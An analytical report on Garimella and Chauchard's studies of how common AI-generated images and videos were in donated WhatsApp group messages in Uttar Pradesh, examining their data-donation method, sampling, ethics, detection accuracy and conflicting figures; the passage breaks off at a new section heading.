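# Garimella and Chauchard on how common AI-generated misinformation is on WhatsApp in India

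## How WhatsApp users in Uttar Pradesh came to donate their messages

India voted over six weeks in the spring of 2024. Before the vote, politicians and digital rights groups warned that deepfakes could sway the electorate, according to Interaksyon's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*, a news report from the campaign. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with artificial intelligence to show a real person or event falsely. Nobody knew how many deepfakes Indians were receiving. More than 500 million people in India use WhatsApp, a messaging service owned by Meta. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, which means that only the sender and the recipients can read them, and Meta cannot.

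Garimella and Chauchard (2024) published *How prevalent is AI misinformation?*, a comment in *Nature*, on 6 June 2024, two days after the election results. They found that about 1% of the viral messages they examined contained AI-generated images or video. The messages dated from August to October 2023, well before the campaign. The figure is a share of viral messages, not of misinformation (false or misleading content, however it was made).

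Kiran Garimella is an assistant professor at Rutgers University, and Simon Chauchard is an associate professor at the University Carlos III of Madrid. Chauchard leads POLARCHATS, a project on political misinformation on chat apps in India and Brazil that the European Research Council has funded since 2022. Its progress report to the European Union, CORDIS's *Polarizing Chats?*, describes interviews with the party workers who run WhatsApp groups, a measurement of how much political misinformation circulates in groups, experiments on why people believe it, and experiments on how believing it affects their attitudes. Garimella is the main collaborator on the measurement tool. The report lists what the team wanted to measure, such as the proportion of misinformation among all content and the proportion of groups with a partisan purpose. AI-generated content is not on the list, so the count in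 *Nature* seems to be something of a by-product.

### Groups, forwards and the label

Researchers had previously studied WhatsApp mostly through public groups, which anyone can join with an invitation link from the web. But private groups carry the overwhelming majority of WhatsApp messages, according to *Synopsis* (2025), a paper on detecting trends in encrypted chats.

Because WhatsApp cannot read users' messages to moderate them, it restricts how they are forwarded. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025) describe the rules in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*. A user can forward a message to at most five groups, or to only one if it has already been forwarded several times. WhatsApp labels a message "forwarded many times" after a chain of at least five forwards. Garimella and Chauchard call messages with this label viral.

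The label depends on how many times a message has been forwarded in a chain, so a video that a party worker uploads directly to two hundred groups carries no label, however many people watch it. In the pilot data from India, forwards made up over 23% of all messages, but viral messages, the ones with the label, made up only around 1%. The 1% in *Nature* is a different figure, a share of the labelled messages alone.

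### The donation, step by step

Any member of a private WhatsApp group can export its chat in seconds, but an outsider needs a member's help. Researchers studying private groups therefore have to rely on data donation, in which users agree to hand over data from their own accounts. In *WhatsApp Explorer*, Garimella and Chauchard (2024) describe the tool they built for this and the fieldwork around it. The November 2024 version gives the pilot figures, and the research portal of Universidad Carlos III de Madrid lists the journal version in *Mobile Media and Communication* for September 2025.

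A research associate visits a potential donor, explains the study and hands over a flyer with the researchers' contact details, a hotline number, a plain-language account of the anonymisation and instructions for quitting. If the person agrees, the associate displays a QR code on a tablet. The donor scans it with their own phone, which the associate never handles, using WhatsApp's "linked device" function. People ordinarily use this function to read their messages on a computer, but here it links the research server to the donor's account as another device.

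Garimella and Chauchard preferred to visit people rather than use an online form because scanning a code requires a second screen, which many people in India and Brazil do not own. Early tests also suggested that people trusted the project more when someone came in person. The method relies on an open-source library that automates WhatsApp's browser version. A redesign by Meta could therefore break it, though none had in two years of use.

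Next the tablet shows the names of the donor's groups. The tool preselects every group with more than four members and at least 15 messages in the previous two weeks, and locks the rest. Garimella and Chauchard chose four to exclude conversations as intimate as those of a family with two parents and two children. One-to-one chats never appear, so a donor cannot share one even if asked. These settings have changed over time. In *Collecting WhatsApp Data for Social Science Research*, a draft chapter from September 2023, Chauchard and Garimella give a minimum of six members and ten messages over two months. The main Indian pilot took place that same month, so the *Nature* messages may have been collected under a different rule from the one published later.

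The donor can untick any group and chooses whether to share the past two months of messages, the next two months, or both. When the associate presses a button, the past messages are sent to the server. New messages are uploaded every night until the connection ends automatically after two months, or sooner if the donor logs out. The donor then answers a few questions about up to five of the groups and about their own background. Within a few weeks, they receive a small payment, typically as phone credit.

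### What the researchers keep

Before the server stores any text, a Google service called Data Loss Prevention finds names, phone numbers and email addresses and replaces each with a random token. The team then deletes the key that could reverse the replacement.

The server computes a hash of each picture and video, a short string of characters that identifies the file, and uses it to check whether the same item appears in other donated groups. Software then blurs faces and features such as licence plates, and the team deletes the originals. The team may leave an item unblurred if it appears in at least five donated groups, reasoning that something shared so widely is unlikely to be a private photograph. A member of the core team must look at each of these items and confirm that it contains no personal data.

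This exception matters a lot for a study of deepfakes, because it is hard to judge whether a blurred face is fake. But appearing in five donated groups is a separate test from carrying WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label. Under the protocol as written, a video with that label that reached only two donated groups would have its faces blurred, and a coder would have more difficulty spotting a face-swap in it.

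Garimella and Chauchard also planned an audit in which trained staff would review the material and remove identifying details the software had missed, such as place names, tattoos, distinctive clothes and shop signs. As of November 2024 they had not run it at scale. They acknowledge that perfect anonymisation is impossible. *Synopsis* describes a central server that holds complete messages, with pseudonyms for the senders. It mentions removing email addresses and phone numbers but not names.

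### The people who never agreed

The median group in the Indian pilot had 104 members. When one member donated the group's messages, the researchers also received what the other 103 had written. They had not agreed to this, and most of them presumably never found out.

Garimella and Chauchard list the consent of other group members first among the five ethical and legal problems they discuss, and they accept that a donor (their term is "gateway user") cannot consent on anyone else's behalf. They argue that asking every member would be impractical and perhaps undesirable for the research, presumably because people write differently when they know a researcher is reading. They therefore anonymise the data, reasoning that members who cannot be identified keep their privacy even if they have not consented. They also note that they collect messages only from larger, active groups and only for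 a few months. The project further argues, on CORDIS, that many large Indian groups are private in name only because parties and other organisations add people without properly asking them.

I̶n̶ practice this reply deals with harm much better than it deals with permission.

Anonymisation helps protect other group members from exposure, but they have no say in whether their messages are donated, and only the donor receives the flyer explaining how to withdraw. Chauchard and Garimella acknowledge that anonymisation is imperfect, so they also rely on Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which allows data processing for work in the public interest. They report that ethics reviewers from the European Research Council, Chauchard's university and the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil all approved the design after a year-long review. Garimella (2025),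 in *Data Donation on Social Media*, still counts the exposure of donors' friends and acquaintances among the method's critical ethical problems.

Group chats may also contain evidence of crimes. If the team finds any, it has promised to consult an ethics board of specialists on India and Brazil within three days. It has chosen not to set a general rule for reporting crimes to the authorities, because courts in either country might be politically biased.

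### Random sampling fails, quotas work

Garimella and Chauchard first tried random sampling, in a single district of Uttar Pradesh in August 2023. In this method, researchers draw names by chance from a list of the population, which lets them calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from that population. They planned to contact 800 people but gave up after six days. Despite fairly large payments, the share of contacted people who donated their messages never passed 15%.

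That number understates people's willingness to donate. More than half of those contacted could not have donated because they had no smartphone, no mobile data at the time, or too little activity on WhatsApp. If 15% of everyone contacted donated, then more than 30% of those who were able to donate did so. Some groups were also far more willing than others. Young men, for instance, donated at almost three times the general rate. A bigger budget would have brought in more donors, but Garimella and Chauchard concluded that the sample would still have been biased.

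In September 2023, Garimella and Chauchard switched to quota sampling, in which recruiters find a set number of people from each demographic category without selecting them at random. They hired 35 local recruiters in one district and asked each to find ten donors near home. Because each recruiter supplied only a small share of the donors, the sample drew on many social circles. People may also be more willing to donate when a neighbour they know asks than when a survey company's employee does. The pilot produced 379 donors and 1,094 groups, and cost much less than random sampling.

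This is very probably the material behind the *Nature* comment. In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, a draft on the same AI content, Garimella describes about 400 donors and over 1,000 groups. However, he puts the total at more than one million items, while the *Nature* summary gives roughly two million messages. He calls the donors a convenience sample, meaning people the researchers could easily reach.

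A much larger collection followed between October 2023 and June 2024, with 3,500 donors and 5,953 groups. Liu and colleagues explain that the team picked ten districts of Uttar Pradesh at random and ten villages in each, then used census data to set quotas for age, caste and religion. The team did not try to recruit a representative balance of men and women.

### Whose messages these are

Quotas make donors resemble the population in the characteristics the quotas cover, but they don't correct for other differences between people who agree to donate and those who refuse. People who often forward inflammatory videos, for example, may have good reasons to refuse. Nobody recorded how many people refused in the September pilot, so Garimella and Chauchard don't know the consent rate. They assume it was low, though higher than in the random trial.

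Even a balanced sample of donors can produce an unbalanced sample of messages, because donors who contribute more groups have more weight in a count of messages. In the Indian pilot, upper-caste donors belonged to many more large, active groups than lower-caste donors did, and Hindus to many more than Muslims, so they contributed more groups each. The youngest donors contributed the fewest groups, which partly offsets young men's greater willingness to take part.

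Without quotas, donors can all come from one narrow group, as happened in an earlier use of the same tool. In the summer of 2023, a local researcher recruited donors in a village in Jharkhand, a state in eastern India, for *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2024). All 31 donors from the village were Hindu men between 21 and 34, although Muslims made up a significant part of its population.

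Donors in the pilot donated the vast majority of the groups that the tool offered them, so there is little sign that they held back the embarrassing ones. But the tool offered them very little of their WhatsApp. The average Indian donor had about 140 one-to-one conversations and between 14 and 15 groups, and donated roughly three of those groups. This method would miss a cloned voice message that a campaign sent directly to individual voters.

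Garimella defends the sample by arguing that truly viral content reaches so many groups that it will probably surface in a collection of this size, whoever donates. This is persuasive for a video that spreads across all of Hindi-speaking India, but much less so for one that circulates heavily among Muslims, who contributed fewer groups, or in Tamil or Bengali, which few people in Uttar Pradesh speak. Garimella acknowledges that AI content could be more widespread than his sample suggests, because the sample is not representative.

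## The count of viral messages published in Nature

For their comment in *Nature* (volume 630, pages 32 to 34), Garimella and Chauchard approached nearly 500 WhatsApp users in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, with more than 220 million people. They collected about two million messages from August to October 2023, mostly from private groups whose members wrote about religion, education, village life and the news. Many of the users were new to the internet, and the researchers expected these users to know less about generative AI and perhaps to be easier to fool.

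They then examined by hand all 1,858 messages that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times". They began with images and videos that showed clear signs of machine generation, such as odd textures or unnatural blending. They also brought in specialists, who looked for features typical of AI output. Fewer than two dozen messages contained AI-generated content, which the researchers report as 1%. They don't report how many people examined each item or how often those people agreed.

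Garimella and Chauchard worked by hand because, they wrote, no automated method could yet identify AI-generated content at scale. *Synthetic Politics* (2025), a study of the 2024 US election, later used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort about 2.46 million images from the social network X, after the model did very well in a test on 2,400 images. A newer and smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, did less well when *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) tested it on 340 images, half of them AI-generated. It missed about a third of the AI images (16.5% of the whole set) and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others (5.2% of the whole set).

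Those error rates are too high for counting something this rare. Among 1,858 messages with 23 AI items, such a detector would find about 15 of the 23 and wrongly flag roughly 190 other messages, which would put the AI share at 11%. Checking every message by hand was slow but probably the right choice, and people would still need to check what a detector flagged.

### A railway station, muscular monks and Gaza

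Some of the AI images showed a spotless, futuristic railway station with pictures of the god Ram on its walls. People shared them as photographs of a new station at Ayodhya, but no such station existed. Many Hindus believe Ayodhya is Ram's birthplace, and Hindu nationalists demolished a mosque there in 1992. Modern infrastructure is a central promise of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), India's governing Hindu nationalist party, so the images made the government look good. In his draft on the same content, Garimella adds that somebody turned one of the station images into a video with music. He also describes an AI image of Prime Minister Narendra Modi that people passed off as a natural phenomenon in Fiji.

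Some items were about Hindu strength. In some videos, muscular Hindu holy men abused Muslims and recalled the wrongs of Muslim rulers centuries ago. According to the draft, lip-syncing tools can animate a figure like this from one image and an audio file, though the maker still has to produce the image, the speech and the music. Other items were pictures of gods and Hindu men with enormous muscles. Hindu nationalist organisations used images of this kind long before generative AI.

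Only the last weeks of the collection could contain anything about the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The draft describes an AI image of the Israeli army moving through Gaza and a meme in which Mahatma Gandhi rushes to bring Gazans peaceful music and cotton-spinning machines. In *Nature*, Garimella and Chauchard write that some of the fabricated scenes subtly likened the Hamas attack to alleged violence by Muslims against Hindus in India.

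Many of these items are not misinformation in the ordinary sense. A picture of a muscular god contains no false claim about an event, and the Gandhi meme is a joke. The draft also lists soft pornography and inspirational videos. The number of AI items that misled anybody must therefore be smaller than the published count, but the researchers don't say how much smaller. The title of their comment refers to the prevalence of AI misinformation, but the 1% figure covers AI-generated content of every kind. They argue that images which look like animation can still persuade people who already sympathise with the message, but say this needs more study.

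Garimella and Chauchard found no direct evidence that the BJP or any other party had made or spread the AI images. This is weak evidence that no party did, because every message in the count was a forward, and a forwarded WhatsApp message doesn't show who first sent it.

### How precise the 1% is

"Fewer than two dozen" means at most 23, and 23 out of 1,858 is 1.2%. A count as low as ten would also round to 1%.

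If the 1,858 messages were a simple random sample of viral messages, a count of 23 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.9%. This interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling, and the messages were not a random sample. They came from people who agreed to donate, and similar messages were clustered, because a member who likes one sort of video will forward many of them to the same group. Clustering makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. If the messages were only as informative as a quarter as many independent ones, the interval would widen to about 0.6% to 2.7%. Such an adjustment cannot correct for the people who refused to donate.

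The viral messages were also only about 0.09% of the two million collected. Nobody searched the rest for AI-generated content, so the 1% can't be applied to ordinary messages. It also isn't the share of AI-generated content in what people saw, because one viral video may reach a few thousand people and another several million, and WhatsApp doesn't disclose how many people each one reached.

### AI's share of misinformation

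Garimella and Chauchard don't report how many of the 1,858 viral messages were misinformation, so readers can't calculate what share of the misinformation was made with AI. Other studies of Indian WhatsApp groups suggest that many of the messages were misinformation.

The closest sample in time comes from a village in Jharkhand, where Garimella and colleagues collected 604 viral messages between June and August 2023, using the same label to identify them. A fact-checker from the village examined each message with web searches and reverse image searches, which show where else a picture has appeared, and classed 158 (26%) as misinformation. Fact-checking organisations had already debunked 60 of the 158. The people who donated the messages were all young Hindu men, so the figure may not hold for other users.

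An older study covers far more messages. For *Images and misinformation in political groups* (2020), Garimella and Eckles collected 1.6 million images from more than 5,000 public groups on Indian politics between October 2018 and June 2019, a period that included a general election. Three journalists examined 2,500 of the images. From their answers, Garimella and Eckles estimated that about 10% of image shares were obvious misinformation and another 3% were misinformation that fact-checkers had already exposed. The journalists could not tell whether about 42% of shares were misinformation, so the true figure could be much higher. Among the 2,000 most popular images, which are a better comparison for viral messages, the two categories made up about 26%, the same as in Jharkhand.

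Another figure comes from what appear to be the same donors. In *Political Manipulation of the Israel-Hamas Conflict on WhatsApp in India*, Garimella (2026) found 824 viral items about the war in the donated groups from the September 2023 pilot. A journalist classed 15% of them as misinformation.

If 26% of the 1,858 messages in *Nature* were misinformation, there were about 480 such messages. If all 23 AI items were misleading, they would make up just under 5% of that total. If only 15% of the messages were misinformation, or about 280, AI's share would be at most about 8%. These estimates use misinformation rates from other samples, and the real share was probably lower because some of the AI items misled nobody. But AI's share of misinformation could have been several times its share of viral messages and still have been small.

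Fact-checkers' records measure AI's share of misinformation more directly, but they cover only the claims that fact-checkers choose to check. According to Garimella, the Indian fact-checking organisation Boom reported that 13% of misinformation about the war involved AI-generated content, deepfakes or video game footage. The share for AI alone may be lower, because video game footage is not made with generative AI.

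Most of the remaining misinformation probably needed little technology. In the 2018–19 images that Garimella and Eckles studied, about 34% of the misinformation consisted of old pictures passed off as new, 30% of memes with false quotations or statistics, and 10% of photoshopped images. Much of the Gaza material in the 2023 collection also consisted of old pictures passed off as new, such as ones from the war in Syria. Garimella and Chauchard conclude that generative AI might not change the nature of misinformation much, since people can already mislead easily without it.

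In the draft, Garimella offers a further reason why AI was so rare. The BJP has spent more than a decade building a network of party workers who write messages and push them through WhatsApp groups. Making content was never its main difficulty, and a tool that makes content faster doesn't distribute it. On this view, AI might help a new party more than the BJP, though it could also help the BJP tailor messages to particular audiences. The argument is plausible, but the count doesn't test it, because AI content would also have been rare in 2023 if the tools were new and poor at Hindi, a possibility Garimella also raises.

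### What the examiners could have missed

Garimella and Chauchard state that their count leaves out AI-generated text and audio. They don't say whether the 1,858 messages include text messages. If so, the text messages lower the percentage, because they add to the total but can't be counted as AI-generated.

This could affect the percentage quite a bit. In an earlier version of the paper on the Israel-Hamas war, Garimella and Nayak divide the 824 viral items into 226 videos, 282 images and 316 text messages, so 38% were text. If the 1,858 messages had the same mix, only about 1,145 were images or videos, and 23 AI items would be 2% of those. The draft doesn't settle the question. Garimella writes near the beginning that the team checked text, images, audio and video and detected no AI-generated text, but under the limitations he writes that they looked only at images and videos.

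The examiners would also have missed a convincing fake, because they relied on visible flaws, and blurred faces may have hidden some of those. Garimella and Chauchard acknowledge that 1% "might be a slight undercount", but they don't estimate how many items they missed, so "slight" is a judgement. Garimella argues in the draft that most AI content was still fairly easy to detect in early 2024. He may well be right, but the examiners' experience can't confirm it, because they would never have learned of the fakes that fooled them.

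Still, the examiners would have to have missed many AI items for the overall picture to change. If AI content made up 5% of the viral messages, there would have been about 93 AI items, and the examiners would have overlooked three in four. That seems unlikely for images and videos made with the tools of 2023, though it would be a much less safe assumption today.

The count would miss messages that never went viral, even with better detection of AI-generated content. A message written for one voter, or for one caste in one village, is unlikely to pass through five forwards. Garimella accepts that the method filters out such personalised content. He argues that the technology for producing it at scale was probably immature in early 2024, especially in languages other than English, so it was unlikely to be common in rural India. This is a reasonable guess, but he has no data on it.

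### Before the elections

The collection ended about six months before India began voting in the 2024 general election. Garimella and Chauchard describe it as coming "just ahead of major provincial elections", but those elections were in other states. Uttar Pradesh had elected its assembly in early 2022 for a five-year term. Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan, Chhattisgarh, Telangana and Mizoram elected theirs in November 2023. The first three border Uttar Pradesh and share its main language, Hindi, so some of their campaign material probably spread there, although no party was seeking the donors' own votes in a state election.

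The comment has two sentences on the general election and gives no numbers for it. Garimella and Chauchard write that AI content seems to have remained rare during the voting, and that their continued monitoring had detected no significant spike in its use for political campaigning. They report this informally, without saying how many messages they had monitored by then or how large a rise they would have called significant. A change from 1% to 3%, for instance, might or might not have qualified.

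### Conflicting figures

The *Nature* comment, Garimella's draft and the paper on the donation tool, *WhatsApp Explorer*, all describe donations from Uttar Pradesh in the second half of 2023, but their numbers differ.

| | Garimella and Chauchard, *Nature* | Garimella, draft | Garimella and Chauchard, *WhatsApp Explorer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | nearly 500 approached | about 400 | 379 |
| Messages or items | about 2 million | over 1 million | about 418,000 (379 donors at 1,103 each) |
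| Viral messages | 1,858 | about 2,000 | around 1% of messages |
| AI-generated items | fewer than two dozen | fewer than a dozen | no count |
| Description of the sample | representative by age, religion and caste | convenience sample | quota sample |

The number of messages varies almost fivefold, though the number of donors varies only a little. Two million messages from 500 users would average 4,000 per user, compared with 1,103 in *WhatsApp Explorer*. The proportion of viral messages varies even more. If around 1% of messages were viral, as in *WhatsApp Explorer*, two million messages would include about 20,000 viral ones, rather than 1,858.

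The dates are also hard to reconcile. In the March 2024 version of *WhatsApp Explorer*, Garimella and Chauchard write that they had so far refrained from analysing the content of the donated groups. In the paper on the Israel-Hamas war, Garimella quotes a message from 9 January 2024 and attributes the whole dataset to the 379 donors. But the pilot took place in September 2023, and the tool is supposed to disconnect each donor after two months.

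In the 2026 paper, Garimella combines the two descriptions of the sample, writing that the sampling aimed at a convenience sample that would ensure a representative cross-section. "Convenience sample" is the safer description because quotas balance the donors but not their messages.

The disagreement over the number of AI items doesn't matter much, because the share is low either way. Eleven items out of 2,000, the most that the draft allows, would be about 0.55%, compared with the 1.2% that 23 items would give.

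## The authors' later study of images from the 2024 election

Chauchard and Garimella (2026), in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, studied images from the general election, which ran from 19 April to 1 June 2024. They estimate that AI-generated images made up about 1.1% of all the images in data donated from a large set of WhatsApp groups. Most of the AI-generated images were greetings, devotional pictures and patriotic art. Chauchard and Garimella argue that the predicted surge in deepfakes did not happen, and that the hype itself did harm by making it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake.

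The communication scholar Fabio Giglietto writes in a reading note on the paper that 3,547 people in nine districts of Uttar Pradesh donated data covering about 6,500 groups and 5.5 million messages, including 2.1 million images, from March to July 2024. This looks like roughly the same collection that Liu and colleagues describe, which has 2,100,004 images. But they count ten districts and date the messages from October 2023 to June 2024. If their dates are right, many of the images are older than the campaign, and the 1.1% figure is only partly about the election.

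### How the images were checked

Chauchard and Garimella took a random tenth of the images, about 210,000. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download, picked out the ones that might be AI-generated. OpenAI's GPT-4o checked those, and human experts then reviewed the 3,158 images that were still flagged. According to Giglietto's note, AI-generated images were detected in 0.7% of the sample, which would be about 1,470 images. If so, the experts rejected more than half of the images the two models had flagged.

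The fraction of flagged items that really are AI-made is called precision, and here it was about 47%. Recall is the fraction of all AI-made items that the method finds. With both numbers, a flagged share can be turned into an estimate of the true share:

true share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

Multiplying the flagged share by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the items that the method missed. In an invented example, a detector flags 200 of 10,000 images, or 2%. Reviewers find that 120 of the 200 are AI-made, so precision is 60% and the confirmed share is 1.2%. If the detector finds only 75% of AI images in tests, those 120 are three quarters of the real total, which is therefore 160 images, or 1.6%.

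In the WhatsApp study, the flagged share was about 1.5%, and the experts' review reduced it to 0.7%. An increase from 0.7% to 1.1% implies a recall of about 64%.

Chauchard and Garimella checked the recall of the first step, the Gemma filter, by running it on a benchmark of pictures of known origin and by auditing WhatsApp images it had discarded. On the benchmark, it found 98% of the pictures made with Stable Diffusion XL but only 49% of those made with FLUX.1, a more photorealistic generator. The corrected estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 1.8%. In a sample of 210,000 images, sampling error accounts for only a few hundredths of a percentage point, so nearly all of that width must come from uncertainty about recall.

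The human review was worthwhile, as a study without one illustrates. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, an earlier version of *Synthetic Politics*, report that GPT-4o judged 12.3% of images about the US election to be AI-generated. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* gives that detector a false-positive rate of 6.5% and a false-negative rate of 1.6%. A standard correction, which *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) applies to antibody tests, subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged share, then divides the result by recall minus the false-positive rate. This lowers the estimate from 12.3% to about 6%.

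Even the 6% is a rough estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same formula, points out that the formula assumes constant error rates across the whole set. The ordinary pictures in Chen and colleagues' test came from a general collection of web images, and a detector may well make more mistakes on slick campaign graphics.

### Why 1.1% is a lower bound

The correction covers AI images that the Gemma filter missed, but it doesn't seem to cover any that GPT-4o or the experts then wrongly rejected. The audit of discarded images can also miss fakes, because auditors can only count the ones they recognise. Faces in the WhatsApp images were blurred, so if the benchmark pictures had their faces intact, recall was probably lower on the WhatsApp images than on the benchmark.

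All of this would lower the estimate, so the true figure is probably somewhat above 1.1%. If recall had been as low as it was for FLUX.1, the 0.7% would become 1.4%. That assumption is pessimistic for these images, since FLUX.1 came out in August 2024, after the collection had ended. The method would have had to miss 86% of the AI images for them to have made up 5% of the total.

It is safer to read 1.1% as a cautious estimate than as a lower bound, because the experts may also have mistaken some heavily edited human artwork for AI, which would push the estimate up. The risk is greatest with devotional pictures, which were glossy long before generative AI.

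### Two figures near 1%

This study and the *Nature* one measured different things, so comparing their figures doesn't show that AI use held steady through the election.

| | *Nature* comment | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | August to October 2023 | March to July 2024 |
| What was examined | 1,858 viral messages | about 210,000 images, viral or not |
| AI content counted | images and videos | images |
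| Method | inspection by people | two AI models, then people |
| AI share | about 1%, uncorrected | 0.7% detected, about 1.1% corrected |

The 2026 paper also reports that AI images were less likely than other images to reach "forwarded many times" status, so their share of viral images in 2024 must have been lower than their share of all images. Nobody measured the share of all images in 2023, so the two studies can't show whether AI use rose, fell or stayed level.

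The 2026 count covered all images, so it could include pictures that party workers uploaded directly to many groups. The *Nature* count left these out, which was a large problem. The newer figure is therefore better evidence about organised campaigning.

### Good mornings, gods and flags

Most of the AI images had little to do with persuading voters. By Giglietto's account, 67% were "phatic", meaning that they keep people in touch rather than tell them anything, as a good-morning picture does. Another 23% were art or entertainment. Generic greetings and motivational quotes alone made up about a third of all the AI images. This fits the huge increase in devotional AI content that Garimella had noted in his early-2024 draft.

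Only 3.7% of the AI images were explicitly political and 3.1% partisan. If the same proportions hold for the images that the method missed, about one image in 2,500 was both AI-made and explicitly political. Hate speech made up around 1% of the AI images and drew on familiar themes such as "love jihad", a conspiracy theory that Muslim men seduce Hindu women to convert them. Misinformation was also rare, and included pseudoscientific health claims and idealised infrastructure similar to the imaginary station at Ayodhya in the 2023 messages.

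One reason to be careful with "benign" is that the percentages describe only the images that were caught. Recall was worst for the most photorealistic generators, which someone who wants to deceive would presumably prefer. The third of images that were missed may therefore contain more deception than the rest.

The other is how coders decide what counts as political. AI images appeared in religious groups and in groups devoted to the BJP or Hindu nationalism about twice as often as the mix of groups would predict. An image of a muscular Ram may be simply devotional in a family group, but it is at least partly political in a BJP group during a campaign. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed 37 people in India in June 2024, including political consultants, influencers and fact-checkers. They found that creators often made their use of AI obvious and still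 expected the content to persuade people. One consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, said he had made a candidate's picture deliberately cartoonish because people who understand the narrative "do not care whether the image is real". A count of deceptive images would leave out this kind of propaganda.

### Why was there so little?

Chauchard and Garimella suggest that AI images were rare because the technology was awkward to use, cheapfakes cost less and persuade better, and audiences distrusted glossy synthetic pictures. A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI, such as an old photograph with a false caption. Their data come close to directly testing only the explanation about audiences.

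People forwarded AI images less than other images, as would be expected if they disliked the synthetic look. But the greetings among the AI images may also explain this. A greeting for a particular day is out of date the next day, and people can make a new one every day, so each picture is unlikely to go through a long chain of forwards. A better test would compare AI greetings with other greetings, and AI political images with other political images.

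Evidence from other platforms doesn't support a general aversion either. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) studied 82,076 posts on X that users had flagged as misleading, of which 7.3% involved AI. A language model rated the AI posts less believable than the other misleading posts, yet they received about 16% more reposts after adjustment for topic, author and other differences. *The Meme Is the Message* (2024) found that synthetic content on Instagram did not raise engagement by itself but did when combined with memes. X recommends posts to strangers, while WhatsApp users have to choose to forward a picture to people they know, so Indian WhatsApp users might be warier, but this has not been established.

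The argument from technical friction is an interpretation, since the study counted images and did not observe anyone making them. The greetings weaken it somewhat, because people who can make AI pictures of gods in bulk can also make AI pictures of politicians, unless the software refuses. But in early 2024 a convincing fake of a real event was harder to make than a greeting card. If friction was the main obstacle, use should grow as the tools improve. In the United States, at least, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* found a significant rise in detectable AI content from campaigns between 2023 and 2025.

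The cost argument for cheapfakes is strong. Liu and colleagues report that a professional fact-checker classed 401 of 2,019 viral WhatsApp items from late 2023 as misinformation. The items are probably from the same collection. People were evidently misleading each other without much help from AI.

The claim that cheapfakes also persuade better is more doubtful. *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (2024) reports experiments in which participants found deepfakes less credible than cheapfakes with a similar anti-immigration message, but a less credible video can still persuade. For *Beyond Credibility* (2025), Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler showed each of 802 Austrians one of four videos of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One was authentic. The other three, a video with a false caption, a cheapfake and a deepfake, misleadingly suggested that she favoured Christian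 refugees. Viewers rated the deepfake the least credible, about a point below the authentic video on a seven-point scale. Yet the deepfake and the cheapfake both made people more likely to believe the false claim, with no significant difference between them. Only the deepfake significantly worsened opinions of von der Leyen compared with the authentic video.

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* that deepfakes were about as credible as misinformation in text or audio. None of these experiments involved Indian WhatsApp users, and all concerned deepfakes of politicians, while the WhatsApp study counted still images. If cheapfakes persuade about as well as deepfakes and cost less to make, propagandists may have little reason to switch.

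The 2026 results are also compatible with the argument in Garimella's earlier draft that distribution mattered more to the BJP than cheap production. Of the partisan AI images, 84% favoured the BJP, as one would expect if AI material spreads through the same network as other content. But that percentage is based on only around 45 images (3.1% of about 1,470), and it is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the other partisan content favoured the BJP. The draft also suggests that AI helps newcomers most. There is some support for this in the United States, where challengers' campaigns produced significantly more AI content than incumbents' did, but no sign of it in these WhatsApp groups.

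Daepp and colleagues disagree with most of this. They argue that fear of the law, concern for reputation and social context held back deceptive uses of AI more than quality, cost or distribution did. An influencer told them that an arrest had made him more careful about the accuracy of his posts. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI media company, temporarily stopped making deepfakes after one of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal, and later put visible watermarks on his work. Tech Policy Press' *India's Experiments with AI in the 2024 Elections* describes an AI expert who turned down many requests from politicians for unethical deepfakes, including fake audio of opponents making gaffes.

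This means some politicians wanted deepfakes and had trouble finding a respectable supplier. Interviews have their own bias, since people who agree to talk to researchers about propaganda are likely to be the more scrupulous ones, or to present themselves that way. Daepp and colleagues also acknowledge that the restraint is much weaker for anonymous accounts than for people with a reputation and a business to lose.

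## What other observers found, and how the 1% figure entered the deepfake debate

During the 2024 campaign, hundreds of people shared a video in which Amit Shah, India's home minister, appeared to say that the BJP wanted to scrap the quotas meant to undo centuries of caste discrimination. Fact-checkers found that it was a cheapfake, made from old footage with basic editing tools. They told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that most of the false pictures and videos posted during the six weeks of voting were made by similarly simple methods. Pratik Sinha of Alt News, a nonprofit fact-checking website, said he had "hardly seen any deepfake videos that spread misinformation". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan report that another Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly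 ten times as many cheapfakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes.

A few days before the *Nature* comment came out, Garimella told Context, "Maybe 1% of the content we have seen is AI-generated," and added that it was "still a very small percentage of misinformation". The first remark is about all the content and the second is about misinformation, so a reader could easily conclude that AI accounted for 1% of misinformation, which nobody had measured.

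He also said that fact-checkers had checked 40% of the viral content people were forwarding. This looks like the same mistake, because in the Jharkhand village sample fact-checkers had debunked 38% of the viral messages that were misinformation, but only 10% of all viral messages.

### The voices on the tipline

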